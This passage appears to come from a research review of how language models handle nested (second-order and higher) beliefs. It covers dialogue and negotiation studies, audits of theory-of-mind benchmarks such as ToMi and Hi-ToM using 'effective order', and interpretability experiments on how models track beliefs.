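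Third-order questions have the form "Does A believe that B believes that A believes it?" Their answers depend on A's own belief and on what A takes to be common ground, but not on B's belief label.

### What the scores measure

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The GPT models are versions from June 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Respondent | First-order | Second-order | Third-order |
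|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 57.7 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on the other three calls | 64.8 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| People | 85.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Random answers | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.4 |

All 2,104 test questions come from a single conversation, and always answering "no" would score 54%. The human scores come from two graduate students who each answered 30 questions, giving 20 answers per order. They got 17, 16 and 15 right, so the apparent decline is one question from each order to the next. Their true overall accuracy could plausibly be between about 68% and 88%.

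GPT-4's three-point drop from first- to second-order questions is also small enough to be chance. Its low score on both is more informative. Ignoring the outer believer would lower the score by only about five points, so a score of 62.5% suggests that GPT-4 often misjudged what the speakers themselves believed at a given moment. The format may have contributed, because the model saw up to five turns on either side of the one in question. At turn 116, for example, it had already read B's reply and had to set it aside. Many questions also contain awkward double negatives. The students disagreed with the answer key on a fifth of the questions, so some of the key's answers may be wrong too.

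Asking models to think step by step lowered their scores by 1.3% on average. Training Mistral raised its overall accuracy by only about three points, but the share of propositions for which it got every question right rose from 20% to 61%. Soubki and colleagues conclude that the trained model answers very differently. It may have learned to give matching answers at every order of belief, which would often be correct because the speakers usually agree. Their own system, ReCoG, predicts the labels and then applies the answer rules.

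### Two parked vans

Second-order false beliefs occur in recorded talk. In the HCRC MapTask recordings, one person, the giver, describes a route that another, the follower, has to draw. They can't see each other's maps, which differ in places. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) gives a simplified example in which the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's has one. The giver says to go to "the parked van". The follower agrees but heads for the wrong one, and the giver objects. Until then, each wrongly thinks they both mean the same van.

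The correct answer to which van the giver thinks the follower has in mind is the van the giver meant. The inner-belief answer, the van the follower actually has in mind, is the other one. A respondent who ignored the giver would therefore answer incorrectly, an error that Common-ToM questions rarely expose. A respondent who ignored the follower and simply named the van the giver meant would still answer correctly.

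Li, Gatt and Poesio used GPT-5 to label about 13,000 references to landmarks in the 128 conversations. They found that full misunderstandings were rare and arose mainly from duplicated landmarks, which account for only 7.3% of the references. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026) used GPT-5 to label what each person thought the other had in mind for 3,466 of the references, 216 of which had been misunderstood. In a blind check of 60 items, human judgements agreed with 82% of these labels for speakers and 80% for listeners.

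Zhu and colleagues report that their method found 65% of the misunderstandings in the test conversations, but only 26% without the detections that relied on second-order labels. This drop does not show that second-order labels were necessary, because in every pattern behind the removed detections, the speaker and listener also have different landmarks in mind. Comparing their first-order interpretations should therefore have revealed the mismatch.

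### A searcher and a director

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) studies recordings in which a person searches a building while a remote director gives instructions from a partly inaccurate map. It uses only the six dialogues that have video from the searcher's head camera, 1,142 utterances in total.

OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and an 8.5-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma read the transcripts. After each utterance, they recorded any change in what the searcher and director believed, wanted or had agreed to do. Two further fields were for what each person thought the other believed. Human annotators did the same task without the video, and others used the video to produce a reference version. A language model then looked for four types of mismatch with the reference:

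- **Contradiction:** the two versions contain incompatible beliefs.
- **Omission:** a belief or goal in the reference is missing.
- **Unsupported belief:** the record includes something the reference neither confirms nor rules out.
- **False belief:** the record contains some other incorrect belief.

Here, "false belief" means an error in the record, but a searcher's own mistaken belief can be a correct entry. The table totals the mismatches across the six dialogues. The last row gives the percentage of reported mismatches that the researchers judged real when they checked the first dialogue.

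| | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma | People without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| Omissions | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| Unsupported beliefs | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
| False beliefs | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Real mismatches in first dialogue (%) | 88 | 73 | 79 | 52 |

People added the fewest unsupported beliefs but had the most contradictions. These totals are a poor basis for ranking people against the models, because each model judged its own record while Claude judged the human one. Almost half of the errors Claude reported in the human record of the first dialogue were not errors. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge that this may have inflated the human counts. They also note that the human results show how hard the task is without the video.

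The study does not score second-order beliefs separately, although both the models and the annotators recorded them. It includes one second-order error, in which the searcher says "yes" and Gemma records that the searcher knows where a platform and a cubicle are. The reference does not contain this belief.

The video also provides weaker evidence for the second-order fields than for the others. It shows where the searcher was and what was in view, but annotators had to infer what the searcher thought the director believed. The models' instructions may have biased their answers toward agreement between the two people, because in the only worked example with second-order beliefs, both people correctly think that the other believes there is a filing cabinet ahead.

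### Asking negotiators what their partners believe

When models hold the conversation, researchers can question them about it afterwards. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations between models from two families over job offers and supplier contracts. Each deal covered five issues. Each side had a private table of how many points each issue was worth to it, so the researchers knew both sides' true priorities. In half the conditions, the negotiators were allowed to misrepresent their priorities.

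The researchers then kept the transcripts fixed. For each side of each negotiation, they gave a single reader model the transcript and that side's points, and asked for the partner's top priority. The model was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also asked it what the partner believed about that side's priorities. In 72.5% of cases, its answer matched the belief it had reported when reading as the partner.

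Li and colleagues call this a second-order question, but it names only one believer, the partner. The other layer is the respondent's own belief, which Street and colleagues also count. The question has no outer believer to ignore, so the main shortcut is for a negotiator to assume that its own top priority is obvious to the partner and name it.

The researchers conclude that the agents follow the conversation much better than they follow their partner's mental state. They also write that an agent remains accurate about its partner's belief even when that belief is wrong. We can check the second claim using their percentages. Of 320 answers, 232 matched the partner's stated belief and 220 (68.8%) named the agent's own true priority. The partner's belief was correct in 164 cases and wrong in 156.

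Whenever the partner was right, the two kinds of match were the same. Suppose this happened *x* times. Then 232 − *x* answers matched a mistaken belief, and 220 − *x* named the true priority when the partner was mistaken. No answer could do both, so together they cannot exceed 156, which means *x* was at least 148. It also cannot have been more than 164. This gives the following ranges:

| What the answer matched | Partner right (164 cases) | Partner wrong (156 cases) |
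|---|---|---|
| The partner's stated belief | 148–164 | 68–84 |
| The agent's own true priority | 148–164 | 56–72 |

The agents' answers matched the partner's belief at least 90% of the time when that belief was correct, but only 44% to 54% of the time when it was mistaken. The agents cannot always have assumed that their own priority was obvious, because they would then never have matched a mistaken belief. But when the partner was mistaken, they named their own true priority almost as often as the partner's belief. Across all answers, the match rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for the partner's belief than for the agent's own priority. The 95% interval runs from 10.9 points in favour of the partner's belief to 3.4 points in favour of the agent's own priority, so the data do not show whether the answers are better explained by agents tracking the partner's belief or by agents assuming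 their own priority is obvious.

The matches to mistaken beliefs also have a simpler explanation than reasoning about the partner. The same model read the same transcript for both sides. If one negotiator talked mostly about salary, the model may have concluded that salary mattered most to that negotiator, whichever side it was answering for. It could then match the partner's mistaken belief just by picking the issue that seemed most important. Li and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which both answers come from a shared reading of the conversation. Using a different model to answer for the partner would help test this explanation.

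The comparison between 72.5% and 51.2% is also uneven. To match the partner's stated belief, the model has to agree with another reading of the same text, but to find the partner's true priority, it needs information the conversation may not reveal, especially if the partner was free to mislead.

Another of their experiments shows that a reader's own interests can influence its answers. The model read the transcripts as an outside analyst with a stake of its own. It identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its private points matched that negotiator's and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed, although the negotiator's words and offers were identical in both conditions.

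### From beliefs to moves

Live interaction can also test whether a model acts on what it infers. The negotiators in *Mind or Message?* reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but in 76.6% of deals they missed the best outcome on the one issue where both sides had the same preference. They did no better on that issue than a randomly chosen package acceptable to both sides would have. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), negotiating models often identified their partner's priorities early, but this did not reliably give them a bargaining advantage, so a poor deal is weak evidence that a model misunderstood its partner.

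*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) tested models in a cooperative card game where players give each other hints. The models were consistently better at working out what a hint meant than at predicting how another player would interpret it, which the study treats as second-order reasoning. First-order scores also correlated more strongly with success in the game (0.76, compared with 0.58 for second-order scores). Second-order skill may matter less in this game, or the test may measure it less accurately.

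### What recorded and live conversations add

Recorded talk gives some idea of how often people misread each other, which scripted tests cannot do because their writers choose how many misunderstandings to include. In the map conversations, misunderstandings were rare and usually came from an ambiguous description. Second-order false beliefs therefore also arise in ways other than the departures, whispers and lies common in scripted tests. But a random sample of everyday talk provides few questions that can reveal when a model ignores the outer believer, while a writer can put one in every scripted dialogue.

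The answers to scripted questions are also easier to justify. The story of Linda, David and Kailey makes clear who heard which date, whereas a recording may not reveal whether a listener understood or was being polite. Live negotiations fall in between, because the points tables define what each side wants, but researchers have to rely on a negotiator's own report of what it believes about its partner. Li and colleagues caution that this report may not reflect what drove the negotiator's moves.

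One practical advantage of using models as subjects is that researchers can ask them many questions in copies of the same conversation without affecting how the original continues. With people, researchers could pause a map task at a duplicated landmark and ask each person privately which one the other has in mind. The answers would be more direct evidence than an annotator's guess, but the question might make participants suspect that there are two such landmarks.

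## Whether the questions need nested reasoning: audits and controlled tests

Most test writers have not made sure that David is wrong about what Kailey believes. The reasons are easiest to see in short stories about moved objects, where a program can check every question.

### Three stories about milk

Nematzadeh and colleagues built their 2018 test from three such stories. Each starts with Anne and Sally in the kitchen and the milk in the fridge, and Anne later moves the milk to the pantry.

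| Story | Sally thinks | Anne thinks | Anne thinks Sally thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally stays and watches | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| Sally leaves before the move | Fridge | Pantry | Fridge |
| Sally leaves, then returns after Anne has gone | Pantry | Pantry | Fridge |

A model that ignores Anne and reports Sally's own belief is wrong only in the last story.

An even simpler shortcut works in all three. The correct second-order answer is the fridge if Sally leaves and the pantry if she stays, so a model only has to detect whether she leaves. One of the small neural networks in the study may have learned something similar. It usually got the second-order question right but often failed the first-order question in the two stories where Sally leaves, whereas people usually find the second-order question harder. Nematzadeh and colleagues suspected that the network failed because the first-order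 answer differs between those two similar stories. When they changed the data so that both stories had the same first-order answer, even though it was wrong for one of them, the network's median accuracy rose to almost 100%.

ToMi, which Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel published in 2019, adds extra characters and irrelevant sentences to stories of this kind. The version described in *TimeToM* (2024) offers only two places as possible answers, so whenever Anne and Sally disagree, the second-order answer has to match what one of them believes.

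Some of ToMi's published answers were also wrong. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) corrects mislabelled second-order questions and, because the original wording was ambiguous, adds sentences giving each container's location. *Think Twice* (2023) also uses a corrected version. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 30 ToMi stories and found that it did much worse on first-order questions than on simple reading comprehension, and worse still on second-order questions.

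Hi-ToM extended the format to fourth-order questions in 2023. Its stories have five characters, who can each move an object before leaving the room. In some stories, characters then make false claims about where the object is. A listener believes such a claim only if the speaker left the room after the listener did.

*Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) introduced ExploreToM, which uses the A* search algorithm to find stories that models get wrong. But a question can be hard for reasons other than nesting. The paper reports that models fail partly because they lose track of what has happened (poor state tracking).

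### Counting the events behind an answer

You and colleagues introduced effective order in October 2026. To calculate it, start with the outer believer alone, then add the other names one at a time. At each step, find the latest event that settles what that part of the belief chain believes. The effective order is the number of different events found:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}|

Here k is the nesting depth, and s₁ is the event that settles what the first person believes. s₂ settles what the first person thinks the second believes, and so on. The vertical bars give the number of distinct events, so r is between 1 and k. A question has full effective order when r equals k.

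In the visit example, the "Sunday" announcement determines what David thinks, and the "Saturday" announcement determines what David thinks Kailey thinks. These are two events, so the effective order is 2. If nobody had left the room, the "Monday" announcement would determine both, and the effective order would be 1.

Every part of the chain in this calculation starts with David, so it doesn't use Kailey's actual belief. Effective order therefore cannot show whether a respondent who ignores David would answer a question incorrectly. The table compares four versions of the example.

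| Version | Effective order | Correct answer | Kailey's own belief | David's own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 1 | Monday | Monday | Monday |
| The question comes before Kailey returns | 2 | Saturday | Saturday | Sunday |
| Linda never tells David about Sunday | 1 | Saturday | Monday | Saturday |
| The full example | 2 | Saturday | Monday | Sunday |

If the question comes before Kailey returns, it has full effective order, but the inner-belief answer is correct. If Linda never tells David about Sunday, the effective order is only 1, but the inner-belief answer is wrong. An effective order of 1 does guarantee that the correct answer is David's own belief, so a respondent can ignore Kailey.

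You et al. distinguish this defect, in which one event settles several layers, from another in which different events happen to give the same answer. Suppose Linda tells David that the visit has moved to Sunday, and later tells him privately that it is back on Saturday. His own belief comes from her latest message, while his belief about Kailey still comes from the first announcement, which also said Saturday. The effective order is 2, but a respondent who ignores Kailey will still correctly answer "Saturday".

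### What the audit found

You et al. used the records of characters' actions in three tests to work out who had access to each event, then calculated the effective order of each question.

| Test | Nesting depth | Questions | Mean effective order | Full effective order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2 |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 2 | 120 | 1.40 | 40.0 |
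| Hi-ToM | 3 | 120 | 1.68 | 9.2 |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5 |

Someone who considers only the outer believer can therefore answer most of the second-order questions in all three tests. Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions depend on four different events.

Layers collapse in three ways. Both people may witness the latest change together. One of them may leave and return before anything relevant happens, which You and colleagues call an idle gap. Or one statement may settle several layers, for example when a character makes a claim that everyone hears. Idle gaps account for 766 of the 1,275 ToMi questions without full effective order, and for 2,881 of the 3,080 in ExploreToM.

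Deception helps. Among Hi-ToM's second-order questions, 57.8% have full effective order if the story contains claims, compared with 29.3% if it does not.

Another common problem is that the correct answer matches the answer to a simpler question. In 66.7% of Hi-ToM's second-order questions, the correct answer is either where the outer believer thinks the object is or where it really is. At fourth order, 85.0% of the correct answers match the object's real location or the answer for a shorter part of the chain of believers.

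Even if the audit had covered FANToM, effective order might not have revealed that test's apparent weakness. The question about Linda's dog would probably have an effective order of 2, because David learns the breed while Kailey is away and he formed his belief about Kailey before that. But a model could still answer the question correctly while ignoring David.

### Repeated answers and conflicting keys

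Hi-ToM's design lets us check directly for inner-belief answers. Its first-order question asks where one character thinks the object is, and its second-order question asks where another character thinks the first thinks it is. *HI-TOM* reports that 72.4% of GPT-4's second-order answers were the same as its first-order answers. The correct answers were the same in only 30.9% of cases. So in at least 41.5% of cases, GPT-4 gave the same answer to two questions with different correct answers, and at least one of its answers was wrong.

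We would expect this from a model that often ignores the outer believer, but it could also come from a general tendency to repeat answers. Models sometimes ignored the inner believers instead. When asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks a carrot is, one model gave the place where Jack had last seen the carrot.

The answer keys are not fully reliable. Hi-ToM contains every question twice, once for each of two prompt styles. For 138 of its 600 questions, You and colleagues found that the two copies have different official answers. These include 35 of the 120 second-order questions and 55 of the 120 fourth-order ones. A model that always gives both copies the same answer can therefore score at most about 85% at second order and 77% at fourth.

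ToMi has a similar problem. You and colleagues wrote a program to work out the answers, and its output differed from the official key on 32% of the 1,448 second-order questions that ToMi labels as not requiring theory of mind. It matched the key on all 550 of the other second-order questions. The effective-order results do not depend on this key, but many published scores do.

### GPT-4 against a crowd of adults

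Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched adults on higher-order questions. Their test has seven short stories, each followed by 20 true-or-false statements, ten about what the characters think, feel or want and ten about facts. They collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement. GPT-4 judged 88.6% of the mental-state statements correctly, compared with 90.4% for people.

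Street and colleagues based the human score on the answer that more than half of the participants gave to each statement. This score can be higher than the average participant's, so it doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

You et al. audited these statements too. The stories have no record of actions, so the researchers used a language model to identify the relevant events, which makes this part of the audit less certain. The table combines their results with the original scores. Ordinary second-order questions are at published level 3.

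| Published level | Nesting depth | Mean effective order | GPT-4 (%) | Adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.07 | 94.6 | 92.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.50 | 73.2 | 82.1 |
| 5 | 3–4 | 1.50 | 82.1 | 98.2 |
| 6 | 3–4 | 2.00 | 92.9 | 82.1 |

Each level has 14 statements, so a mean of 1.07 at level 3 implies that only one of them depended on two events. No statement above level 3 had full effective order. For 10 of the 21 true statements with a nesting depth of at least three, the nested mental state is explicit in the story.

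Street and colleagues report in their abstract that GPT-4 exceeded adults at level 6, but the difference was not statistically significant and comes from only 14 statements tested under four conditions. They also suggest that people may have done better at level 5 than at level 4 because a new cognitive process starts at level 5. The audit makes this explanation less likely, because the statements at both levels had the same mean effective order. With so few statements, those at level 5 could just have happened to be easier.

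GPT-4 therefore understood these stories about as well as most adults in a large group. This result is weak evidence of whether it could keep several conflicting views apart, and Street and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to dialogue.

### A test designed around who knows what

You and colleagues built their own test, HopToM, by deciding who would know what, and which questions to ask, before writing any stories. They designed ten situations with features such as secret observation, deception and late arrival. They then wrote ten variants of each, changing the names, settings and objects, and presented every variant both as a story and as a script with spoken lines and stage directions.

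Each text has five questions with full effective order, one for each nesting depth from one to five. You et al. call these certified questions because they checked by hand which event settles each layer. Each text also has four control questions, one for each depth from two to five. Most controls depend on fewer events than their wording suggests. The rest have the same correct answer as a simpler question.

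The table shows the percentage of certified questions that four models answered correctly in their own words by direct answering.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
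| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

The average score fell most, by 29 points, between first- and second-order questions. Second- and third-order questions were about equally hard, and two models did better on the third-order ones. The 200 questions in each column are variations on only ten situations, so one unusually hard situation could noticeably lower a score.

The slight rise at fifth order may reflect a shortcut. In the certified questions, each added layer depends on an earlier event, so the answer to the deepest question is one of the first things the story mentions. "Saturday" has the same weakness in the visit example. You et al. changed the stories in other ways to make this pattern harder to exploit, but they acknowledge that a model could sometimes succeed by naming an early location.

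Certified questions do not rule out other shortcuts either. You et al. also tested two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They split the certified questions with two or more believers by whether a simple answer, such as the inner-belief answer or the object's real location, would be correct. Gemma got 64% right and Qwen3 56% when a simple answer was correct, but both got 10% when none was. On second-order questions, most of the models' wrong answers were what the inner believer actually thought. This is the clearest evidence from these tests that models sometimes ignore the outer believer. The scores for the four larger models combine both kinds of question.

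The four larger models scored only about 4 to 11 points higher on controls than they averaged on the certified questions from second to fifth order, though this comparison is rough because the control scores cover only the prose stories. Still, such a small difference suggests that the number of events explains only part of the difficulty. The models may also have had trouble following the stories, as their first-order scores suggest.

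### Time to reason, and answers to choose from

The low scores come from direct answering. When You and colleagues turned on extended reasoning alone, the average rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. They do not report second-order scores for this setting. With chain-of-thought prompting, the models averaged 62.0% on second-order questions about the prose stories, compared with 44.6% in the table.

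The larger models' direct answers are therefore a poor guide to what they can do when given time to reason. The researchers ran these tests in September 2026 and did not cover the strongest public models of December 2026, which are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

Giving models a list of possible answers had an uneven effect. Each list contained the correct answer, "I don't know" and five wrong answers taken from the same situation. The wrong answers could include the answer for a shorter part of the chain. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 900 questions about the prose stories, including controls.

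| Model | Own words | Seven options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2 | 30.0 |

Opus 5.5 went from the lowest score to the highest by a wide margin. On the certified questions alone, it improved from 35.2% to 89.2%. GPT-6 Sol's small gain could easily be due to chance, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse.

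You and colleagues note that options can provide clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers, but can also bias its choices, so they treat the answers in the models' own words as the main result. But those answers may also understate what Opus 5.5 can work out. If the options gave the answers away, the other three models should have benefited more, though the experiment does not show what Opus 5.5 did differently. Its 33% on second-order questions is therefore weak evidence that it cannot reason about nested beliefs, and its 92.4% with options is weak evidence that it can do so without help.

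The answer format also affects comparisons with other tests. Hi-ToM and ToMATO offer answer options, as do half of FANToM's belief questions. A higher score on one of these than on HopToM could come from the format, the events in the story, or both.

### People found the questions hard too

You et al. also gave three of the stories to 20 people recruited through a Chinese online survey panel, who could not reread a story while answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the control scores at third and fifth order calculated from the combined results.

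| Questions | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Controls | None | 76.7 | 55.0 | 41.7 | 11.7 |

At second order, people did much better on controls than on certified questions. We would expect this gap if they often answered by considering only one person or one event. It also fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that people did badly on deep questions once they could no longer answer by following only part of the chain.

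However, each percentage comes from only three questions, which may be why people did as well on third-order certified questions as on first-order ones. Participants also answered all the certified questions about a story before the controls. They therefore had more practice when they answered the controls, but their memory of the story may have faded.

The human scores are not a fair baseline for the models, because the models had the text in front of them. People got only 58.3% of the first-order questions right, so many had probably forgotten or misunderstood part of the story. Participants were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the more confident participants were not noticeably more accurate overall.

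### Two broader tests from 2026

Other recent tests disagree on how much harder second-order beliefs are. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, on 46 kinds of task. They report that average accuracy was about 15% lower on second-order false-belief tasks, and on others in which something unexpected happens, than on first-order tasks. The models had to choose from four options without explaining their answers.

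The comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra layer. Half the questions in CogToM's two basic false-belief tasks, presumably the "first-order" tasks here, are second-order, and the stories labelled second-order also include third-order questions.

Two trained annotators also agreed less often on the second-order stories. While the test was being built, they chose the same answer for 71.67% of these questions, compared with 96.25% in the basic task about an object's location. The researchers then revised or discarded flawed questions, so the final set should be clearer, but ambiguous questions may still cause some of the models' difficulty.

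Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, did not find a steady decline. Instead of asking about one belief, they had models read short stories and list the relevant facts and what each character believed. They scored each list by how well it matched a reference list, with a penalty for both missing and unmatched entries. These are the results for the four models with the highest overall scores, out of 100:

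| Model | Facts | First-order beliefs | Second-order and higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.1 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.1 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.8 | 51.5 | 46.5 |

Six of the nine models scored higher on nested beliefs than on first-order ones. For most, the larger drop in scores was between stating the facts and saying who believed them. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out what each person knows, even without nesting.

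The scores depend heavily on how the lists are compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged whether entries matched them. With Llama 3.3 as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking changed little. The models being tested were also older than those tested on HopToM.

Bawatneh and colleagues also found models that answered every question about a story correctly but listed some beliefs wrongly. In their example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly says that Bob will look in the box, but gets Bob's belief about Alice's belief wrong. Bob should think that Alice still believes the ball is in the box. If the model instead records that he thinks she believes it is in the basket, it has given the inner-belief answer. A second-order question about Bob would expose this mistake, even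 though the question's effective order is only 1.

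## What happens inside a model when it answers

Suppose a model is asked what David thinks Kailey thinks, and it answers "Monday", which is what Kailey actually thinks. The answer alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Researchers can investigate by changing the model's internal calculations and seeing whether the answer changes. This requires full access to the model, so the experiments below use open models, whose developers have released the trained parameters.

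### Two ways to interfere with a model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A process called attention can add information from earlier tokens to a token's activation. The model predicts the next token from the last token's activation.

In one technique, researchers block the question and answer from attending to one passage, then measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used a version of this method to study how models recall facts. It also warns that blocking attention at one layer does not undo what passed between the same tokens at earlier layers. Even blocking attention at every layer can let information through, because a later passage may have picked it up from the blocked one.

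The other technique, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the Colosseum sentence again, but replace one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that this result shows only that the change is enough to alter the answer. The model may not need that activation, and other paths through the model may have the same effect.

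### Looking back at what a character did

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching to study how language models answer questions about very short stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. Unless the story says otherwise, neither sees what the other does, so the correct answer about the other person's container is "unknown".

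The main subject was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the researchers found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They describe it roughly as follows:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the marks for Bob and the bottle together with the drink's own mark.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model uses their marks to find the matching drink. This gives it only "the first drink".
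4. It uses that mark to retrieve the word "beer".

The researchers call each retrieval a lookback. Their best evidence for two lookbacks comes from a story whose correct answer was "coffee", the second drink. They copied into it the last token's activation from another story, where the answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. At that stage, the activation evidently specified which drink to retrieve but not its name.

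Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should know about the coffee. The model then uses another lookback, from the question to the sentence about who can see whom. The evidence suggests that this lookback retrieves the mark for the observed character, Carla, though this is less certain.

Prakash and colleagues did not test nested questions. Their main stories test ignorance rather than false belief, because a character who misses an event never had a belief about the container involved. Preliminary experiments on BigToM, an earlier set of stories that includes false beliefs, suggested a similar mechanism in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but the model stored the information in different parts of its activations.

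A lookback of this kind could produce an inner-belief answer. If a model looked up Kailey and the visit, it would find "Monday" without looking up David. This is speculation because the experiments covered only first-order questions that the models answered correctly.

With three characters, none of the three models reliably answered questions that depended on who could see whom. The mechanism may change in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examines lists of statements such as "Pete loves jam" and "Ann loves pie". With 20 statements, one model relied on position for those at the beginning and end. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of its behaviour, and the model relied more on the words themselves, for example using "Ann" to find "pie". The same general pattern appeared in nine models.

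### A store and a selector

Each container in Bob's story holds only one drink, but a false belief gives the same thing two values, one believed and one real. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this case in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using items such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for small parts of a model's activations that controlled whether it answered "blue" or "red", and found two with different roles.

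The first, at the colour word, stores the colour. The researchers located it by finding which part they had to replace to change an answer about Anna's belief. Replacing the same part also changed answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of the effect in the three main models. The colour is therefore stored in much the same way whether it is the real one or the one Anna believes is real.

The second, at the end of the question, selects which colour the model reports. To check that it didn't simply carry a colour, the researchers copied it from a sentence about someone's belief that involved a different object and a third colour. A model that had been about to give the cup's real colour, red, switched to Anna's colour, blue, and never gave the third colour. Copying from a sentence about reality had the opposite effect.

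The belief selector can change an answer, and OLMo-2-7B also needs it to answer belief questions correctly. When the researchers removed it from a normal run, the model's accuracy on these questions fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. They found the store and selector in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The same store is involved when a model has to infer Anna's belief from what she saw. Steele and colleagues suggest that a lookback supplies the colour in that case.

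### Ben, Anna and the blue cup

In an appendix, Steele and colleagues report preliminary results for second-order belief. The model reads that Ben thinks the cup is blue and that Anna knows it is really red, then has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". Guessing between the two colours would give 50% accuracy.

Base models, which have learned only to continue text, failed at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, began to succeed at about 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 9% as a base model and 94% after instruction tuning. The base model usually named the cup's real colour.

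The item detects models that report reality or Anna's own belief. However, the correct answer, "blue", is also Ben's own belief, so a model can pass by ignoring Anna and reporting what Ben believes. The item also lacks any statement that Anna knows what Ben thinks.

A second version has the same weakness. One character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another moves it. The mover knows that the first character missed this, so the correct second-order answer is again what the first character actually believes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored between 57% and 65%, down from 88% on the first version. It mostly chose between the places by the order in which the text mentioned them.

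Instruction tuning may help models use an ability they already have. When given a few worked examples, the base models scored only 11% at 7 billion parameters and 37% at 14 billion. A prompt that set out two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, raised the scores to 99% and 100%. Steele and colleagues conclude that the base models can combine the two layers when prompted. But the first step already gives the right answer, so a model could succeed by repeating it.

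The researchers also looked for the store and selector in second-order questions:

| | Store | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B, base |
| Finding | First- and second-order questions share it | Second-order questions have their own |
| Effect of using one order's component on the other | 90% to 100% of its usual effect | None |

The shared store is weak evidence of nested reasoning because we would expect both questions to use the same store even if the model answered the second-order question by reporting Ben's belief. The separate selector is more informative because that experiment used a deception story with three values, in which the nested belief differed from the first-order belief. The selector suggests that the model distinguishes the two questions. But each finding comes from one model, and no model has shown both.

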